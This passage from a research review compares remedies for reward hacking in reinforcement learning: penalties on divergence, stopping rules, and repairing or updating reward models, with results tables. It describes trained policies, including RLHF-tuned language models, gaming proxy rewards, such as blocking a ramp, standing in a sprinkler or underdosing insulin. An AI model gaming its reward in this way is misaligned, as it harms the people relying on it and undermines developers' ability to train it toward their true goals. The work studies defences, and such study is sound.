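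Suppose r = 0.8. If the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 at a χ² of 1, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 but χ² to 4, the bound becomes (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8, which is negative. The true reward may still have improved, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

The second recommendation is to apply the penalty to the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. This makes no difference to a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the whole answer counts as one action. In longer tasks, small changes in action can add up. If a policy gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin at each dose than the initial policy would, its actions stay close to the initial policy's while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

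Laidlaw and colleagues tested both ideas in five settings. Three were Pan and colleagues' traffic, Covid and insulin simulations. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes in a small grid world, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The fifth was RLHF, with a larger reward model as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength. The χ² column gives the better of two versions of the penalty, one based on states alone and one on states and actions.

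| Setting | Initial policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | χ², states reached | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

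For RLHF, the χ² penalty applies to whole answers.

Training with the χ² penalty improved every policy, whereas training without a penalty left every policy worse than the one it started from. In traffic and insulin, the penalty achieved about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward, which is a strong result for limiting optimisation. But in the Covid setting it achieved only 16%, and the best penalty tested there, a KL penalty on states, reached only 21%. The Covid proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, and staying near the initial policy provides no information about that cost.

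These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because choosing the best strength required the true reward. The theorem's recommended strength depends on r, and estimating r also takes some knowledge of the true reward. Only the RLHF proxy was a learned reward model. The researchers didn't train a policy on the true reward in that setting, because they found that enough optimisation could hack the larger reward model too.

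### When to stop

Developers can also limit optimisation pressure by stopping training before the true reward falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to work out when to stop. As in Skalse and colleagues' theorem, each reward has a fixed direction of steepest increase. The possible policies fill a region with flat sides. Training first moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If this is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, both rewards rise. Once the policy reaches a side of the region, it can only move along that side, which may raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

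Suppose a robot has one hour to divide between cleaning a kitchen and a bedroom. Its proxy reward is 2 per hour in the kitchen and 1 per hour in the bedroom, but the true reward is 1 and 2 per hour respectively. The reward vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) are 37° apart. Starting from an idle robot, training adds two minutes in the kitchen for every minute in the bedroom until the hour is full. The robot then spends 40 minutes in the kitchen and 20 in the bedroom, and earns a true reward of 1.33. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if the robot moves time from the bedroom to the kitchen, so training ends with 60 minutes in the kitchen and a true reward of 1.

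Karwowski and colleagues stop training when the proxy reward's gain per unit of distance falls below

sin θ × its steepest possible rate

where θ is an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. For the cleaning robot, the steepest rate is √5, or 2.24, so with θ = 37° the threshold is 1.34. Along the side of the region the rate drops to 0.71, and training stops at the best point on its path.

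The rule is deliberately pessimistic, because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. If only the kitchen mattered, the true direction would be 27° from the proxy's and continuing would raise the true reward from 0.67 to 1, but the rule would still stop at the same point.

In simulations with grid worlds and randomly generated tasks, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented this every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a reliable upper limit, θ, on the angle. If the real angle is larger, the policy may do as badly as it would without the rule.

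### Restraining only the suspicious images

The same trade-off between safety and progress arises in training image generators, so *GARDO* applies the KL penalty to only about 10% of images, those whose proxy rewards seem least trustworthy. To find them, it takes the share of the batch that each image outscores on the proxy reward and subtracts the average share that the image outscores under two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy reward, but only 20% and 30% on the other two, gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 and probably receives the penalty.

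GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the KL divergence grows too large, so the penalty doesn't permanently tie the policy to its starting point. Separately, it increases the advantages of good images that differ from the rest of their group.

The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image shows the right objects in the right numbers and positions. They did not use the preference scores HPSv3 and PickScore in training.

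| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty protected image quality but lost much of the progress on the task. GARDO kept that progress and most of the quality, though both preference scores ended slightly below their initial values. The paper also reports good results on Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO used the same two models to select which images to penalise.

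A separate counting test shows more directly that keeping a generator close to its initial policy can limit how well it learns a task it could rarely do before. After training on one to nine objects, the generator had to draw ten, which the initial model managed only 1% of the time. It succeeded 9% of the time after training with a strong KL penalty on every image, 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO.

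GARDO is not a pure case of optimising less, though. Its two extra reward models contribute new information about which scores to distrust.

### A separate ceiling for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that applying the same optimisation pressure to every prompt causes hacking, because prompts differ in how high a good image can score. They scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the score ranges differed clearly between prompts. If the best image possible without hacking scores 0.9 for one prompt and 0.6 for another, a method that pushes both towards 0.9 can reach that score for the second only by exploiting the reward model.

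They trace the problem to a common training loss that subtracts the reward from a global constant. As written, the constant doesn't affect the loss's gradient, so it can't cause the overshoot. Their more convincing argument is that the loss keeps pushing the reward up even after an image has reached its prompt's ceiling.

The proposed method sets targets for each prompt. Before training, the generator produces a set of images, and several reward models score them. The targets are the images on the Pareto frontier: those for which no other image in the set scores at least as high on every reward model and higher on at least one. For example, if three images score (0.8, 0.3), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.2) on two reward models, the first two are on the frontier and the third is not. Training then moves weaker images' scores towards the frontier, using optimal transport to match them to the targets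 with the least total movement. This resembles Su and colleagues' video method, which stops raising a score once it matches that of a comparable real video.

A target taken from the generator's own samples is a conservative estimate of the true ceiling, because training might produce better images than any of those samples. Ba and colleagues therefore update the frontier during training for reward models that agree well with human preferences. ICT and HP, the two they trust, predicted human choices 88% of the time, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP.

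The weaker reward models are used more cautiously. A vision-language model checks for early signs of damage, removes the reward model responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. In an experiment with CLIP alone, the CLIP score had risen by 7.3% after 400 steps, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

With the full method, 48% of images beat the baseline on two reward models at once, but only 17% beat it on all four. People preferred the method's images nearly 80% of the time. These results can't show how much the prompt-specific ceilings helped, because the method also changes the reward by dropping unreliable reward models.

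### Repairing a reward where it is too generous

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave the optimiser free and correct the proxy reward instead. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), adds a learned correction to a hand-written proxy and improves it in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect preferences between its attempts and those of a reference policy.
3. Fit the correction to all the preferences so far, and repeat.

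Comparing the trained policy with a reference policy exposes the proxy's mistakes quickly. In the traffic simulation, for example, the trained policy blocks the ramp and the reference policy imitates ordinary drivers. Suppose the proxy scores the blocked ramp 10 and ordinary driving 6, but the annotator prefers ordinary driving. Raising the 6 or lowering the 10 by the same amount would reduce the usual Bradley–Terry loss equally.

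PBRR adds two terms to the loss. The first keeps the correction near zero for both attempts in a pair that the proxy already ranks correctly. If the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, the second term keeps the correction near zero for the preferred attempt, so the correction has to lower the other attempt's reward. A correction of −6 would reduce the blocked ramp's reward to 4, giving ordinary driving an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Without these terms, the repaired reward tended to overrate the reference policy's mediocre actions.

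The researchers tested PBRR in the traffic, Covid, insulin and tomato settings, with simulated preferences and three runs per method. It matched or beat every alternative in all four, including constrained training with the best penalties from *Correlated Proxies*. After two rounds it was well ahead of the others, except in traffic, where learning a reward from scratch did equally well. Its final policies outperformed the reference policies, and PBRR remained competitive when the reference policy was random.

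PBRR was designed on the assumption that errors in a proxy are mostly overestimates, but it still did best when the proxy also underrated good behaviour. In the insulin setting, for example, the proxy penalises healthy but expensive treatment.

Continuing to optimise a repaired reward tests it more thoroughly. In traffic and Covid, longer training on the repaired reward gave the same or better results, as we would expect if the repair had removed the errors that training could reach. In the insulin setting, performance eventually deteriorated. PBRR had made that reward safer only for about the amount of training used during the repair.

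### Updating the reward model during training

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step without new human labels. The reward model receives the policy's hidden states (the internal numbers the policy computes while processing an answer) along with the answer's text. A small added module combines the two. To limit computation, R2M trains only this module and the final scoring layer.

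R2M builds its training pairs from the reward model's own scores, with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. A second loss term spreads out the scores within each group.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for chat models.

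| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Fixed | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Fixed, after extra training on preference pairs | 32.2% | 30.5% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.8% | 31.0% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 34.5% |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 26.4% | 25.4% |

The policy moved further from its starting point with R2M than with the fixed reward model, yet its answers were better and slightly shorter. This is hard to explain if distance from the initial policy causes the damage. The poor result with noise suggests that the hidden states contain useful information about quality. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

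Even so, the experiment is weak evidence about reward hacking. Training on the fixed reward model also raised the win rate well above the initial 22.6%, so there may have been little overoptimisation to prevent, and R2M may simply have been a better reward model.

Because R2M labels its own training pairs, it could also reinforce existing errors. If the reward model overrates apologies, it will probably label an apologetic answer the winner in its next training pair. The hidden states might correct some of these mistakes, but nothing outside the system does. Spreading out the scores carries a similar risk, since GARDO's developers found that magnifying tiny score differences encouraged hacking. In R2M, however, the spreading term helped, and removing it lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%.

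### What each remedy costs

Limiting optimisation pressure works even when no one knows what is wrong with the reward. However, it sacrifices some improvement, from a slight amount in the traffic simulation to most of the possible gain in the Covid one. The error also stays in the reward, so a policy trained later with a weaker penalty or more training can still exploit it.

Optimising less also requires human labels, because somebody has to choose the penalty or the stopping point, and a good choice depends on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* could set its penalties using a simulator that measured the true reward exactly.

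Changing the reward can recover improvement that is lost by optimising less, but it needs information that the old reward lacked. PBRR needs preferences in every round, *CriticHack*'s re-rendered reward needs a simulator that can restore objects, and ArtifactReward needed about 200 labelled images. A repair can also introduce errors. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a language model more confident and less accurate. In the PBRR experiments, several competing repair methods got worse at times as they received more preferences, because a small change in the reward could produce a very different policy.

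None of these studies compares the two approaches under the same budget. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest, but their purely constrained baseline received no preferences, while PBRR received a new batch every round. Their reference policies were also weak by design, which handicaps any method that must stay close to them. PBRR matched or beat two other baselines that combined preferences with a constraint, but these also differed in how they chose or learned from the comparisons, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

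A fair comparison would give each approach the same number of human judgements and the same amount of computing. One group of runs would use the judgements to choose the penalty strength and stopping point for the original reward. The other would use them to repair the reward, setting some aside to decide when to stop. Independent judges would then score the policies from both groups. Repeating this with several budgets would be useful, because a few dozen judgements might be enough to choose a stopping point but too few to repair a reward.
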